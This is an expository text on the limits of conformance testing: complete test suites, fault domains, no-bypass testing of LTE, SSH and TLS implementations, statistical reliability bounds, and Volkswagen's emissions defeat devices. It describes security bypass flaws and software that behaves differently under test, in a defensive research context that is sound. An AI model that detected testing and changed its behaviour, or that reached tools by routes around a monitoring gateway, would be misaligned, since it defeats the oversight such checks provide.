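For a specification with n states and |I| inputs, P contains n|I| + 1 sequences, one for each transition plus the empty sequence. Each extra state multiplies the size of the suite by roughly |I|. With two states and ten inputs, P has only 21 sequences, but with six extra states (k = 6) the suite has about 21 million distinct sequences, even if W contains a single input. About 19 million of these are not prefixes of longer ones and so need their own test, which would take 22 days at ten tests a second.

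Six extra states is not many for software. Vaandrager and colleagues point out that each additional Boolean variable in an implementation can double the number of states. Ten independent Boolean variables could give a two-state gate 2,048 states. The researchers find the long interest in this fault domain "somewhat surprising", since a tester who sees only external behaviour usually has no sensible way to set a small bound.

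Counters can also make a complete suite too large to run. If a gate refused 100 times and then stopped refusing, the W-method would need k = 100 to guarantee catching the fault, and the suite would have about 4 × 10³⁰ tests. A single test with 101 runs would expose the fault, but the tester would have to think of it. Although that test gives no general guarantee, in practice it may be more useful than a suite that is complete only for a small k that nobody can justify.

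### Distance from known states

Vaandrager and colleagues propose a different fault domain that limits how far away the extra states are, instead of how many there are. The tester chooses a set A of input sequences, usually the shortest ones that reach each state of the specification. The first part of the domain contains every product whose states can all be reached by a sequence from A followed by at most k further inputs. The second part contains every product in which two sequences from A lead to equivalent states. A suite that is complete for the whole domain is *k-A-complete*. Maarse had proposed completeness for the first part in a 2020 master's thesis.

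The rationale for the domain is that A represents common scenarios, such as a successful login, and that bugs often add states within a few steps of them. The proof above used the number of states only to show that each state was within k inputs of a known one, so the rest of the argument still works if the tester assumes this directly. For the gate with A = {ε, *a*} and k = 3, the 24 tests that cover products with five states also cover products with up to 23 states, provided each state is within three inputs of one of the two known states. A model of the FreeBSD 10.2 TCP server has 55 states and 13 inputs. For a specification of that size, k = 2 covers some products with as many as 9,309 states.

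Vaandrager and colleagues present this as a solution to Hennie's problem, because the number of states can now grow appreciably without enlarging the suite. I would qualify that claim only for faults that take a long input sequence to reach, as opposed to those that add many states within a few inputs.

The faulty gate's counter states form a line, and the last one is three inputs from the start, so the guarantee still requires k = 3. For a counter that goes up to 100, it still requires k = 100. The suite still grows exponentially in k.

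Vaandrager and colleagues prove that two established methods, Wp and HSI, produce k-A-complete suites, so both are complete for the larger domain. So is the original W-method, which is a special case of Wp. The Wp-method needs fewer tests than the W-method because it uses all of W only up to a certain depth, and after that only the sequences that distinguish the expected state from the others. The HSI-method gives each state its own set of sequences, so that the sets for any two states share a sequence that distinguishes those states.

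Three methods that produce smaller suites, H, SPY and SPYH, are complete for a bounded number of states but not always for the new domain. The counterexample for SPYH uses a turnstile with the same structure as the gate, with a coin in place of an approval and a push in place of a run. In the gate's notation, the W-method at k = 1 gives the tests *rrr*, *aaar*, *aarr*, *arrr*, *rar* and *arar*. SPYH keeps the first four and replaces the last two with *rarar*, which saves a test by treating the state after a refused run as the starting state. This is safe for products with up to three states, but a five-state turnstile in the new domain passes all five SPYH tests and fails *arar*. Someone who buys a "complete" suite therefore needs to know which fault domain it is complete for.

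Testers can also check a suite without knowing how its designers made it. The tests form a tree that branches wherever two of them diverge, and Vaandrager and colleagues give conditions on this tree that guarantee k-A-completeness. A program can check these conditions in time proportional to the square of the number of nodes. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a suite that fails the check may still be complete.

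To see whether a small k is realistic, they measured distances in 92 models that researchers had inferred from the responses of products implementing four security protocols (DTLS, TLS, SSH and EDHOC). The sequences in A came from ordinary exchanges such as completed handshakes. The largest distance was at most six in every model and at most three in 83 of the 92. Among 169 versions of two TLS libraries, it was at most two in 160 and three in the other nine.

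These figures are encouraging, but they probably understate the distances. The methods that learn such models use conformance tests to look for mistakes, so a model would lack any state too deep for those tests. Even a small k can require a very large suite. One DTLS client had 16 inputs, 14 states that the ordinary exchanges reached, and a distance of six. For a specification of that size, k = 6 means about 3.5 billion sequences before adding W. The distance was large because the client wrongly accepted a message, which opened a second path through the handshake. A suite with k = 2 finds that bug with about 54,000 sequences. As with the faulty gate, a suite can find the fault when it is still far too small to guarantee finding it.

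### Products with more than one correct answer

The W-method assumes that the specification fixes a single output for each input. Many standards leave a choice. Suppose the gate may answer an approval with either "ok" or "busy", and stays in its current state if it is busy. Jan Tretmans's relation *ioco*, short for input-output conformance, covers specifications of this kind. Write out(X after σ) for the outputs that X can give after the trace σ. A product I conforms to a specification S if

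out(I after σ) ⊆ out(S after σ) for every trace σ of S.

A product conforms if, after any trace that the specification describes, it gives only outputs that the specification allows at that point. Silence counts as an output, so a gate that hangs when the specification requires an answer does not conform. A tester can observe silence only by waiting for a fixed time, which brings back the problem of choosing a deadline.

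The relation is permissive. A gate that always answers "busy" conforms, although nobody can use it. The condition also covers only traces of the specification, so if the specification doesn't say what happens when somebody sends an "override" message to a locked gate, the product may do anything after that message, including making the payment. For a safety invariant, the specification therefore has to list the forbidden inputs and the required refusals.

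Tretmans, in *Repetitive Quiescence in Implementation and Testing (Extended Abstract)*, gives an algorithm that generates a suite that is sound (it never fails a conforming product) and exhaustive (it catches every nonconforming one), but the suite can be infinite. Van den Bos, Janssen and Moerman (2018), in *n-Complete test suites for IOCO*, note that Tretmans's later method of generating tests at random will eventually find any fault, but with no upper limit on the number or length of the tests needed.

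*Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* (2014) shows that a finite suite can be complete for a predefined fault domain under certain assumptions about the specification and the implementation. One obstacle is that a single product state can satisfy two different specification states. If one state allows the outputs x and y and another allows y and z, a product that always outputs y satisfies both, and no test can determine which of the two it is in. Earlier methods excluded such specifications. Van den Bos and colleagues allow them and construct a finite suite that is complete for all products with at most n states.

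Their suite also requires fairness in test execution, which means that if the laboratory repeats a test, the product must eventually show all the responses it is capable of. The theorem does not specify how many repetitions are enough. If a gate wrongly lets a run through once in a million attempts because of a coincidence of timing, a thousand repetitions will most likely all be correct. No finite amount of testing would justify the conclusion, even though the number of test sequences is finite.

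*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the W-method to machines that can be in several states at once or whose transitions carry numerical weights. One example accepts a sequence of the letters a and b if the third letter from the end is an a. A deterministic machine needs eight states to do this because it has to track the last three letters. A nondeterministic machine needs only four because it can follow every possibility for which a is third from the end, and it accepts if any of them is correct. The new method gives a suite of 24 sequences at k = 0. For longer versions of the example, the suite grows with the square of the length, while a suite for the equivalent deterministic machines grows exponentially.

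Kocsis and colleagues make clear that the smaller suite has a different fault domain. It covers certain nondeterministic machines, but it covers deterministic machines only if they have at most four states, whereas the larger suite covers bigger deterministic machines. The nondeterminism they consider also differs from the kind in ioco. Whether a machine accepts a given sequence never varies between runs, so the method does not apply to a gate that sometimes returns "busy". The method does apply in principle to probabilistic machines, but the expected result of each test is then an exact distribution of outputs, and a laboratory can only estimate a distribution by sampling.

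### When the assumptions are credible

Fault domains are one case of a more general idea. *Testing can be formal, too* (Gaudel, 1995) starts from an exhaustive set of tests, usually infinite, and shows that under minimal hypotheses about the program, passing all of them is equivalent to being correct. Inferring correctness from a finite part of this set requires further hypotheses. A *uniformity hypothesis* is that the program treats all values in some class alike, for instance that the gate handles payments of 10 and 10,000 euros the same way. A *regularity hypothesis* is that if the program is correct on all inputs up to a certain size, it is also correct on larger ones. A bound on the number of states justifies a regularity hypothesis. For example, if a product has at most five states and answers every sequence of six inputs as the gate should, it also answers all longer sequences correctly.

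In later slides, Gaudel (2017) writes that there is no sensible way to test a system that could be "any demonic system". Some assumptions are reasonable, for example that the program implements Boolean values correctly. Testers can check other assumptions by analysing the code, running preliminary tests or using what they know about the environment. Bernot (1992) describes an approach in which developers prove the crucial properties and test the rest. Most safety invariants would count as crucial properties.

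The W-method's assumption is most credible for small controllers and protocol components whose designers can list every variable that persists between inputs. Chow similarly argued that a bound on the number of states is reasonable after "adequate effort" in analysing the specification and constructing the design. But the OSI rules keep this knowledge of the product's internals from the laboratory. A supplier may be able to justify k = 3, but an independent tester who sees only the product's outputs has to take it on trust. For a program with a database, a cache or a log file, a small bound on the total number of states is false. A bound on distance is more plausible for such a program, unless it counts things.

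Real software also receives far more distinct messages than any model has inputs. When a tester models all payment requests as a single input *r*, the completeness theorem applies to the product only if the product treats all these requests alike. If this uniformity hypothesis is false, no value of k restores the guarantee. The proof also assumes that every restart returns the product to the same initial state. It would fail if the faulty gate kept its counter on disk, because each test could then start from a different state. Time-dependent behavior, such as an approval that expires after a minute, is a further complication. *k-A-Complete Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines with Timers* (Pellen, 2025) extends k-A-completeness to machines with timers.

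Suites built this way can be useful even when their assumption fails. Vaandrager and colleagues cite experiments by Hübner, Huang and Peleska, who inserted faults into a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. Suites from the W- and Wp-methods detected faults significantly better than random testing, including faults outside the fault domain. This is a good reason to use the methods, but nobody had hidden those faults on purpose. A tester looking for a deliberate back door is in the position of Moore's experimenter. A password of eight letters and digits adds only about eight states to a product, but a complete suite would have to try all of the roughly 218 trillion possible passwords.

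## Testing that a check cannot be skipped

When a complete suite is impractical, a tester who wants to know whether anyone can skip a check has to choose the attempts that seem most likely to succeed. An ordinary test of a payment gate confirms that approved payments go through and that an unapproved one does not. A no-bypass test tries to get a payment through without an approval, by every route the tester can find. This involves the following work:

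- List the paths to the payment system. Besides the gate, these might include an administrator's console, a nightly batch job and an emergency override that the supplier has declared "not supported".
- Send messages out of order, for example a run while the gate is still processing the approval.
- Leave out steps, such as the login that should come before the approval.
- Break the inputs. An approval might have an invalid signature, belong to another payment, or contain a value that the standard reserves for future use.
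- After every attempt, look at the payment system to see whether money moved, whatever the gate replied.

The tester should also repeat the attempts in each state, since a gate might reject an unsigned approval before login but accept it afterwards. Even a short list of 20 broken messages, sent on three paths in five states, produces 300 tests.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers' standard description of a check that nobody can skip goes back to a planning study that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force in 1972. A *reference monitor* decides whether to allow each attempt by a user or program to reach something protected. The mechanism that implements it must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

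A black-box test can show that the mechanism is sometimes skipped, but it cannot prove that the mechanism is always invoked. It can also try some forms of tampering, such as sending messages that alter the data the check relies on, but it cannot cover what an administrator or another program on the same machine might change. It also cannot measure the mechanism's size. This is a serious gap, because a small mechanism would let an analyst establish by reading the code that it is always invoked and tamperproof.

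A flaw in libssh, a library for building SSH clients and servers, shows why a check that always runs can still fail. SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Normally the client sends its credentials and the server replies with a success message. In libssh, both sides used the same table of routines for incoming messages. If a client sent the success message itself, the server ran the routine meant for clients and marked the session as authenticated. Winter-Smith (2018) explains in *Technical Advisory* that the server did check the session's status before opening a channel, which a client needs to do anything useful. This check ran every time, but it was not tamper-proof, because the client had already changed the status it read.

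To reveal this flaw, a tester would have had to send the server a message that only servers should send, and then try to open a channel. Tests with right and wrong passwords would have missed it. Winter-Smith found the flaw by reading the code. The libssh project released corrected versions in October 2018, nearly four months after it learned of the problem. Winter-Smith warned that servers on which this bypass failed might still be open to manipulation by other messages meant only for clients.

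### Forbidden messages and mobile phones

Researchers have measured how mobile phones, which must pass an official suite, respond to messages they should ignore. The phones use LTE, the fourth-generation mobile standard developed by the international body 3GPP. Because anyone with suitable radio equipment can pose as a base station, LTE requires a phone to ignore many kinds of message until it and the network have authenticated each other and agreed on keys. After that, the phone must check an authentication code on control messages before it acts on them, which is a no-bypass property with the code as the check.

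The official suite contains few tests of whether a check can be skipped. *Sherlock on Specs* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) counted 665 tests for NAS, the protocol layer between the phone and the core network. Only nine concerned security, and they covered two requirements. *DoLTEst* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2022) examined an earlier version of the suite and also included RRC, the layer between the phone and the base station. Of 993 test scenarios, 14 were negative tests that specified how the phone should react to a message with forbidden content or without integrity protection. By contrast, most of the basic-call tests in ETSI's internet telephony suite are negative.

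One reason for the shortage is that tests take a lot of work to write. According to Chen and colleagues, 53 technical staff and 52 companies produced 815 LTE and other 3GPP test procedures in one year, but by the end of 2021 the project had reached only 37% of the goals set in 2020.

Park and colleagues built their negative tests by reading the NAS and RRC specifications for statements about messages that a phone must not accept. They turned these statements into 17 rules for generating tests. If the specification listed the allowed values of a field, the rule used all the other values, and if it did not mention the field, the rule used every possible value. For instance, before secure communication begins, a network may ask a phone for its subscriber number but not for its device serial number. The rule for this case generated requests for everything except the subscriber number, with different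 security headers and with either a blank or a random authentication code. The 17 rules produced 462 messages. The researchers sent each message to phones in four states, ranging from having no keys to being fully registered, which made 1,848 tests.

The researchers first assumed that a phone should silently drop every message. When a phone did something else, they checked the specification and asked a 3GPP representative about three unclear points. They then removed any test whose message was legitimate. For most message types, a reply shows that the phone has processed the message. Three types have no reply, so the researchers looked for the message's effect instead. For example, after sending a message that sets the time, they checked whether the phone's clock had changed.

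The tests covered 43 phones, whose baseband processors (the chips that handle the radio protocols) came from five makers, and found 26 flaws, 22 of them new. Of the 43 phones, 39 had at least one flaw, though the only flaw in seven of those was that they ignored a request they should have answered. In the most serious case, phones with Qualcomm chips accepted almost any NAS message without checking its authentication code if one header field had a value meant for a different type of message. The check worked with ordinary header values, so these phones would probably have passed a single test with a wrong code. Qualcomm has since patched the flaw.

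Three phones accepted an instruction to set up connections for data and signalling before they and the network had authenticated each other, which the researchers list as an authentication bypass. Another flaw, which a manufacturer had fixed in 2016, was back in its latest chips. A permanent negative test in the official suite could have caught its return.

Some of the gaps are in the standard itself. Every phone reported its radio capabilities to a network before security was active, which earlier researchers had called a vulnerability. But the standard says only that the network "should" wait. The 3GPP representative said the standards body had tried to make the rule mandatory, but some equipment makers had objected because of performance. Park and colleagues had to drop this test because a phone that reports its capabilities early still conforms.

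### Testing what the tester cannot see

Chen and colleagues built Contester for requirements that a tester cannot directly trigger or whose result it cannot directly observe. One such requirement protects phones against fake base stations that send rejection messages. If a certain rejection arrives without integrity protection, the phone must start a timer with a random value between 30 and 60 minutes and try to connect again when it expires, instead of staying offline until somebody restarts the phone. A tester connected by radio cannot see the timer, but can see whether the phone tries to connect after it expires.

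Contester uses language-processing software to extract such cause-and-effect links from the 575 pages of the NAS specification. It joins them into a graph and looks for a chain that starts with a message the tester can send and ends with one the tester can receive. Chen and colleagues call this positive testing because each test looks for an action that the standard requires, but many of these actions are defences against forged messages.

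The researchers selected 50 security requirements. Their simulator could not fully handle the 23 that involve moving a phone between networks, and the tool found no chain for another five. For the remaining 22, it generated 143 test procedures, 136 of them correct. Testing 20 phones and two USB modems took 34 days, most of which the system spent waiting for timers. The devices violated the requirement in 197 of the 484 combinations of device and requirement, and 190 of these violations were new. Every device violated at least three requirements. Twelve accepted messages with an already used sequence number, and 14 accepted messages protected with keys they should have deleted.

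This total is much higher than the 26 flaws found with DoLTEst, partly because Chen and colleagues count a violation separately for each device, while Park and colleagues count a flaw once, however many phones have it.

The figure of 197 could also be too low or too high. Contester reports that a device conforms to a requirement if it passes any of the test procedures for that requirement. This is too lenient for a safety property, because a phone that meets the requirement in one situation and violates it in another counts as conforming. On the other hand, a failed test could result from a fault anywhere in the chain. If 3GPP had official tests for all the other links, the researchers attributed the failure to the security requirement, because commercial phones must pass those tests before release. But a phone can pass the official test for a link and still behave differently in the state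 Contester puts it in.

The same release rule is the main evidence that the phones in these studies had passed the official suite. Chen and colleagues rely on the rule rather than on certificates for individual models, and Park and colleagues do not say which of their phones had certificates. If the manufacturers followed the rule, most of the violations could have been present in phones that passed honestly, because the suite had no test that would have detected them.

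Manufacturers have patched several of the flaws, and 3GPP has tightened its rules for networks. *CITesting* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Release 17 of the standard requires a network to reject failed authentications cleanly. Release 18 adds that the network must leave the subscriber's stored connection and security data unchanged when authentication fails. People had long assumed this as a general principle, but earlier versions did not state it. The new wording gives network testers a requirement to cite, but it adds no negative tests to the suite for phones.

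Son and colleagues' own tests show how to observe an effect on one phone that may not appear in the network's replies to another. One phone sends messages to the network under a second phone's identity, without valid authentication. The test system then has the second phone use its connection, to check whether the network still has the right data for it. Son and colleagues found between 16 and 59 distinct violations in each of four core network products.

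### Learning a product's states from outside

The LTE tests start from requirements in a specification, but *state-machine learning* needs only a list of messages and a way to reset the product. A program called the learner sends sequences of these messages and records the outputs. If two sequences are followed by the same outputs whatever the learner tries next, it treats them as leading to the same state. It builds a table of states like the gate's, then searches for a sequence on which the product's outputs differ from those in the table. The learner uses each difference to correct the table and stops when the search finds no more.

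On the faulty gate, a learner would soon have two states, Locked and Approved, and a table identical to the specification. Only a sequence with four runs in a row would show that the table is wrong. De Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, search for sequences that expose such errors with a modified W-method, which requires choosing how many extra states to allow for. With one extra state, the search would miss the fault, and the learner would output a model of a correct gate. With two, the search would find the four runs, and the learner would then add the hidden counter's states.

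A person or a model checker inspects the finished table for routes that should not exist. This can reveal a bypass that nobody guessed in advance, as long as the bypass uses messages on the list and the search goes deep enough.

De Ruiter and Poll applied the method to nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and found new security flaws in three of them: GnuTLS, OpenSSL and the Java Secure Socket Extension. Each server had a different model, although all of them implemented the same standard. The model of GnuTLS 3.3.8 had 12 states, some of which duplicated the normal handshake (the opening exchange that sets up the keys). A keep-alive message sent during the handshake moved the server into these duplicate states.

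The keep-alive message had emptied the buffer in which GnuTLS stored handshake messages for the final check that both sides' records matched. In the learner's runs the records no longer matched, so GnuTLS ended the connection. A test of the final outcome would have recorded a correct refusal, but the extra states in the model led the researchers to the fault in the code. The model of version 3.3.12 had seven states, and the extra states were gone.

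In *A messy state of the union*, Beurdouche and colleagues (2015) also tested popular TLS implementations, and in many of them found unexpected transitions that had stayed hidden for years. TLS supports many combinations of authentication modes, key exchange methods and extensions, and each may require a different sequence of messages. An implementation has to combine all these sequences in one state machine. If the state machine is too strict, the implementation may not work with other products, and if it is too permissive, it may accept a sequence that breaks the protocol's security. Interoperability trials tend to reveal only excessive strictness, because products that follow the protocol do not send the forbidden sequences. Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025) have since used state learning on a much larger scale, learning 1,304 TLS models in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of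 TLS State Machines*.

### Ten SSH servers and one simple rule

A recent change to SSH added a rule that is unusually simple to test. In the Terrapin attack, published in 2024, an attacker between client and server uses optional handshake messages to delete the beginning of the encrypted session without either side noticing. The remedy, called strict key exchange, includes a rule that a server must end the connection if it receives any message that the handshake does not require.

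Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning*, learned 33 state machines from ten servers that had adopted the remedy. Their list of 94 messages included some that only a server should send and some with no defined meaning. To look for errors in the learned models, they inserted every combination of up to two extra messages at every position in a normal handshake. This gave about 133,000 sequences for most types of handshake, and they added 10,000 random ones.

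Seven of the ten servers broke the rule. Some blocked particular messages instead of allowing only the necessary ones, and let a few others through that they should have blocked. Two lifted the restriction before the handshake was over. libssh did not enforce it for one type of key exchange. Two of the seven had severe vulnerabilities. An outsider could run code on the Erlang server without logging in. On the Tectia server, an attacker intercepting the connection could log a user into the attacker's own account and then see what the user typed.

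The Erlang server stayed silent when the forbidden requests arrived and sent the results only after the handshake. A tester who took that silence for a refusal would have passed the server. The researchers became suspicious because, in the learned model, one of these requests changed the server's state. Park and colleagues acknowledge that DoLTEst has the same weakness, since it usually treats a phone's silence as a rejection.

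A test that judges a server by its immediate reaction can also fail a safe product. When a forbidden message arrives, Bitvise's server sometimes sets an internal flag and waits until the end of the handshake to close the connection. This departs from the wording of the rule, but no session that contains a forbidden message gets past the handshake. Bäumer and colleagues therefore confirmed a violation only if such a session could reach the login stage.

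Most of the developers had trouble testing their own patches because their SSH software could not produce a handshake that broke the rule. Negative tests require a client that can break protocol rules in a controlled way, and Bäumer and colleagues had to write one.

Their choice of sequences also let the search finish in under four minutes on the OpenSSH server. The researchers stopped the Wp-method, which gives a completeness guarantee, after about 36 hours and 4.5 million queries. Both searches had found the same six states of the key exchange. However, the faster search gives no guarantee about a bypass that requires three or more extra messages.

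### Paths nobody listed

*The Closer You Look, The More You Learn* (McMahon Stone, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) describes a small protocol with a back door that opens after a long series of identical opening messages, at a depth of at least 11. A standard learner needed about 360,000 queries to find it and had not finished after a million. Many studies set a much lower depth limit, such as two, and would miss it. The researchers compare the example to a real flaw in a Wi-Fi product, which allowed a weaker cipher after three failed steps of the handshake, much as the faulty gate gives way after three refusals.

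The tool StateInspector reads a program's memory while the program runs, so it can detect a new state before that state affects any output. It does not need the source code, but the tester must be able to monitor the program on the machine running it.

Searching deeper does not help when a message or an interface is missing from the list. A learner can only combine the messages it has, so its models would not show an override that responds to any other message. Testing an SSH server over the network does not test a separate management port, and testing a gateway for an AI agent's tool calls would miss a direct connection from the agent to a tool. Park and colleagues say they would not be surprised if others found more flaws in phones that had passed all their tests, because they wrote the rules by hand and cannot guarantee that the rules are complete.

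A source-code analyst can instead start from the protected action and trace everything that leads to it. Designers can make this easier by reducing the number of paths. If the payment system accepts only instructions signed with a key that only the gate holds, a payment by another route fails unless somebody has obtained the key or the payment system does not check signatures properly. The tester can then concentrate on the key and the signature check. Bäumer and colleagues similarly recommend that protocol designers enforce defences cryptographically where possible, because mistakes are easy to overlook in rules that rely on each program to reject the right messages. They add that a cryptographic record of the handshake would not have prevented the Erlang flaw. The attacker was the client and could have produced a valid record of its own forbidden messages.

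## What a long run of passes says about the failure rate

A tester who cannot show that nobody will ever skip a check may still hope to show that skips are rare. Suppose the gate gives a wrong answer with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent. All n tests then pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n passes, set this probability to 5%:

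(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 passes and no failures, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication.

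The 95% means that if p were above 0.3%, fewer than one in twenty runs of 1,000 tests would be free of failures. The probability that this particular gate's failure rate is below 0.3% also depends on how likely such a low rate was before the tests, so it need not be 95%.

The tests must also be drawn at random from the kind of use the claim covers. For the gate, each test should be a whole session. The faulty gate passes 1,000 single-run tests if the laboratory restarts it before each one, but the 0.3% bound then holds for the first run after a restart and not for the fourth.

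### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, the same calculation uses hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and the 95% upper bound on the rate after T hours without a failure is about 3/T. The best-known target, for civil aircraft, is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of flight. Supporting that target by testing alone would take 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 34 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel.

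The target failure rate is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That estimate covers only one of the many systems on board.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a stricter target of a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average. They calculated that if a system only just met this target, a laboratory testing one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies would reduce the wait to 114 years, but they noted that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten.

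Testers normally fix the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli also considered whether the trend of improvement could replace some of the testing time. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. But a flight control system that reads ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. When they extended the trends for all six programs in the experiment to that level, they found that the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find, depending on the program.

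The returns diminish because frequent faults tend to appear first, and fixing a rare one improves the failure rate only slightly. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

Separate teams can also write several versions of the program and combine their outputs by vote. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, independently of one another, two of them fail together at a rate of only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that failures coincided much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every team to handle correctly, so versions tend to fail on the same ones. Butler and Finelli add that checking for rare coincidences would take as long as testing a single highly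 reliable system.

Systems that are seldom used and quick to test need far less testing time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting Butler and Finelli's target takes an expected 16 days of testing. They considered this case irrelevant to flight control, but it matters for software like the gate. A laboratory running 100 sessions a second can complete three million in under nine hours and, if all pass, claim a failure probability below one in a million per session.

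In the retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated runs feasible. They wrote that the main doubts then concern the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether an answer is right. An oracle that misses one wrong answer in a thousand barely weakens a claimed failure rate of 0.3%, but one that always misses a certain kind of wrong answer can make three million passes worthless. They also objected to being credited with a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, because the limit depends on the system, the other evidence and the budget. Their basic message still held, and some requirements had become harder to meet. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per demand, a hundred times stricter than that of the earlier Sizewell B.

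### Letting other evidence count

A clean test record is rarely all that an assessor knows about a product. Bayesian statistics combines test results with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believed about the failure rate beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini start with a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then

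t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an assessor starts with no knowledge of a system's reliability, 1,000 hours without failure justify only an even chance that it will survive the next 1,000. For an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, the same assessor needs 10⁹ hours without failure, which is again too long to test. An assessor who wants an even chance of surviving a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must already believe before the test that the system has roughly an even chance of surviving a million.

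Such a belief needs a justification, and a developer's record is one candidate. But if a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, even assuming that the new project resembles the old ones.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, found a better use for evidence about how developers built and checked a product. Such evidence says little about whether a product fails once in 10⁵ or 10⁶ demands, but it may support a probability P that the product has no relevant faults at all. The assessor doesn't need to specify how bad the product would be if it did have faults. Among all the possibilities, the least favourable is that every faulty version fails with the same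 probability q on each demand. After a clean demands, the probability of surviving b more is then

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(a+b)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^a]

and the assessor uses the q that makes this as small as possible. A very large q is not the worst choice, because the tests would almost certainly have exposed it. A very small q is harmless. With P = 0.9, 1,000 clean demands and 100 still to come, the worst q is about one in 1,000, and the formula gives a survival probability of at least 99.6%. An ignorant assessor with the same test record would get about 91% from the earlier formula.

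The guarantee weakens as the assessor looks further ahead. Over an unlimited future, the worst case falls to P, here 90%, since a fault can always be rare enough to have escaped the tests. P is hard to justify because, as Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge, nobody can be certain that a developer's earlier products were free of faults, only that they survived scrutiny and long use.

More cautious assumptions about the failure rate can greatly increase the number of passes needed to support a reliability claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how many demands without a failure justify a 99% probability of surviving the next 46. If the assessor considers all failure probabilities equally likely before testing, 4,602 are enough. If the assessor assigns probabilities only to three broad ranges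 of failure probability and assumes the worst within each, one choice of ranges requires 46,861. One failure raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320, respectively. For some choices of ranges, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure.

These calculations still assume independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and shows that more clean runs can eventually reduce the confidence a cautious assessor should have in a bound, if the assessor has only weak evidence and allows that one outcome may depend on the last. A mediocre system would also produce a long clean record if its successes came in long streaks.

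According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at the standard's most demanding level, but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Chosen tests and hostile users

The 3/n bound does not apply to a conformance suite, because designers choose the tests to cover requirements instead of drawing them at random from use. Most of the basic-call tests in ETSI's telephony suite send the terminal something wrong, unlike most real calls. If a terminal passes all 111, the formula gives 2.7%, but this is not a bound on the failure rate for real calls. Running the suite a thousand times doesn't help either. If the terminal is deterministic and restarts before each test, it produces the same 111 results every time.

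Chosen tests can still be better than random ones at finding faults, but nobody can convert that advantage into a failure rate. For example, one test with an expired approval may be more likely to find a fault than 10,000 ordinary payments with fresh approvals.

Even when the sampling is perfect, a low failure rate does not show that a safety invariant holds. Suppose a gate gives way after 30 refusals instead of three. A tester restarts it before each test and sends 31 inputs, flipping a coin to choose between `approve` and `run` each time. The test exposes the fault only if all 31 inputs are `run`, which happens once in 2³¹ tests, or about 2.1 billion. After a million clean tests, the tester can correctly claim that fewer than three in a million such tests would fail. But an attacker can choose the inputs, and anyone who sends `run` 31 times gets through.

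To have a 95% chance of finding the fault this way, the tester would need to run 6.4 billion tests, which would take 74 days at a thousand a second. Sampling from real customers could take even longer, since most people stop after a few refusals. Yet a badly written script that retries a refused payment every second would trigger the fault by accident in half a minute.

A low failure rate supports the claim that accidental failures are rare under the conditions the tester sampled. It supports the claim that nobody will bypass the invariant only if nobody searches for failing inputs, or if searching finds them no more often than guessing would.

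### Volkswagen's defeat devices

The reasoning so far assumes that a product behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Volkswagen broke this assumption with its diesel cars. Official emissions tests took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published speed profile. Software in the cars monitored signals such as speed, steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test, the software ran the emissions controls at full strength, and on the road it cut them back. US law calls such a mechanism a *defeat device*.

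In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both met the limit on laboratory rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road as well. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat.

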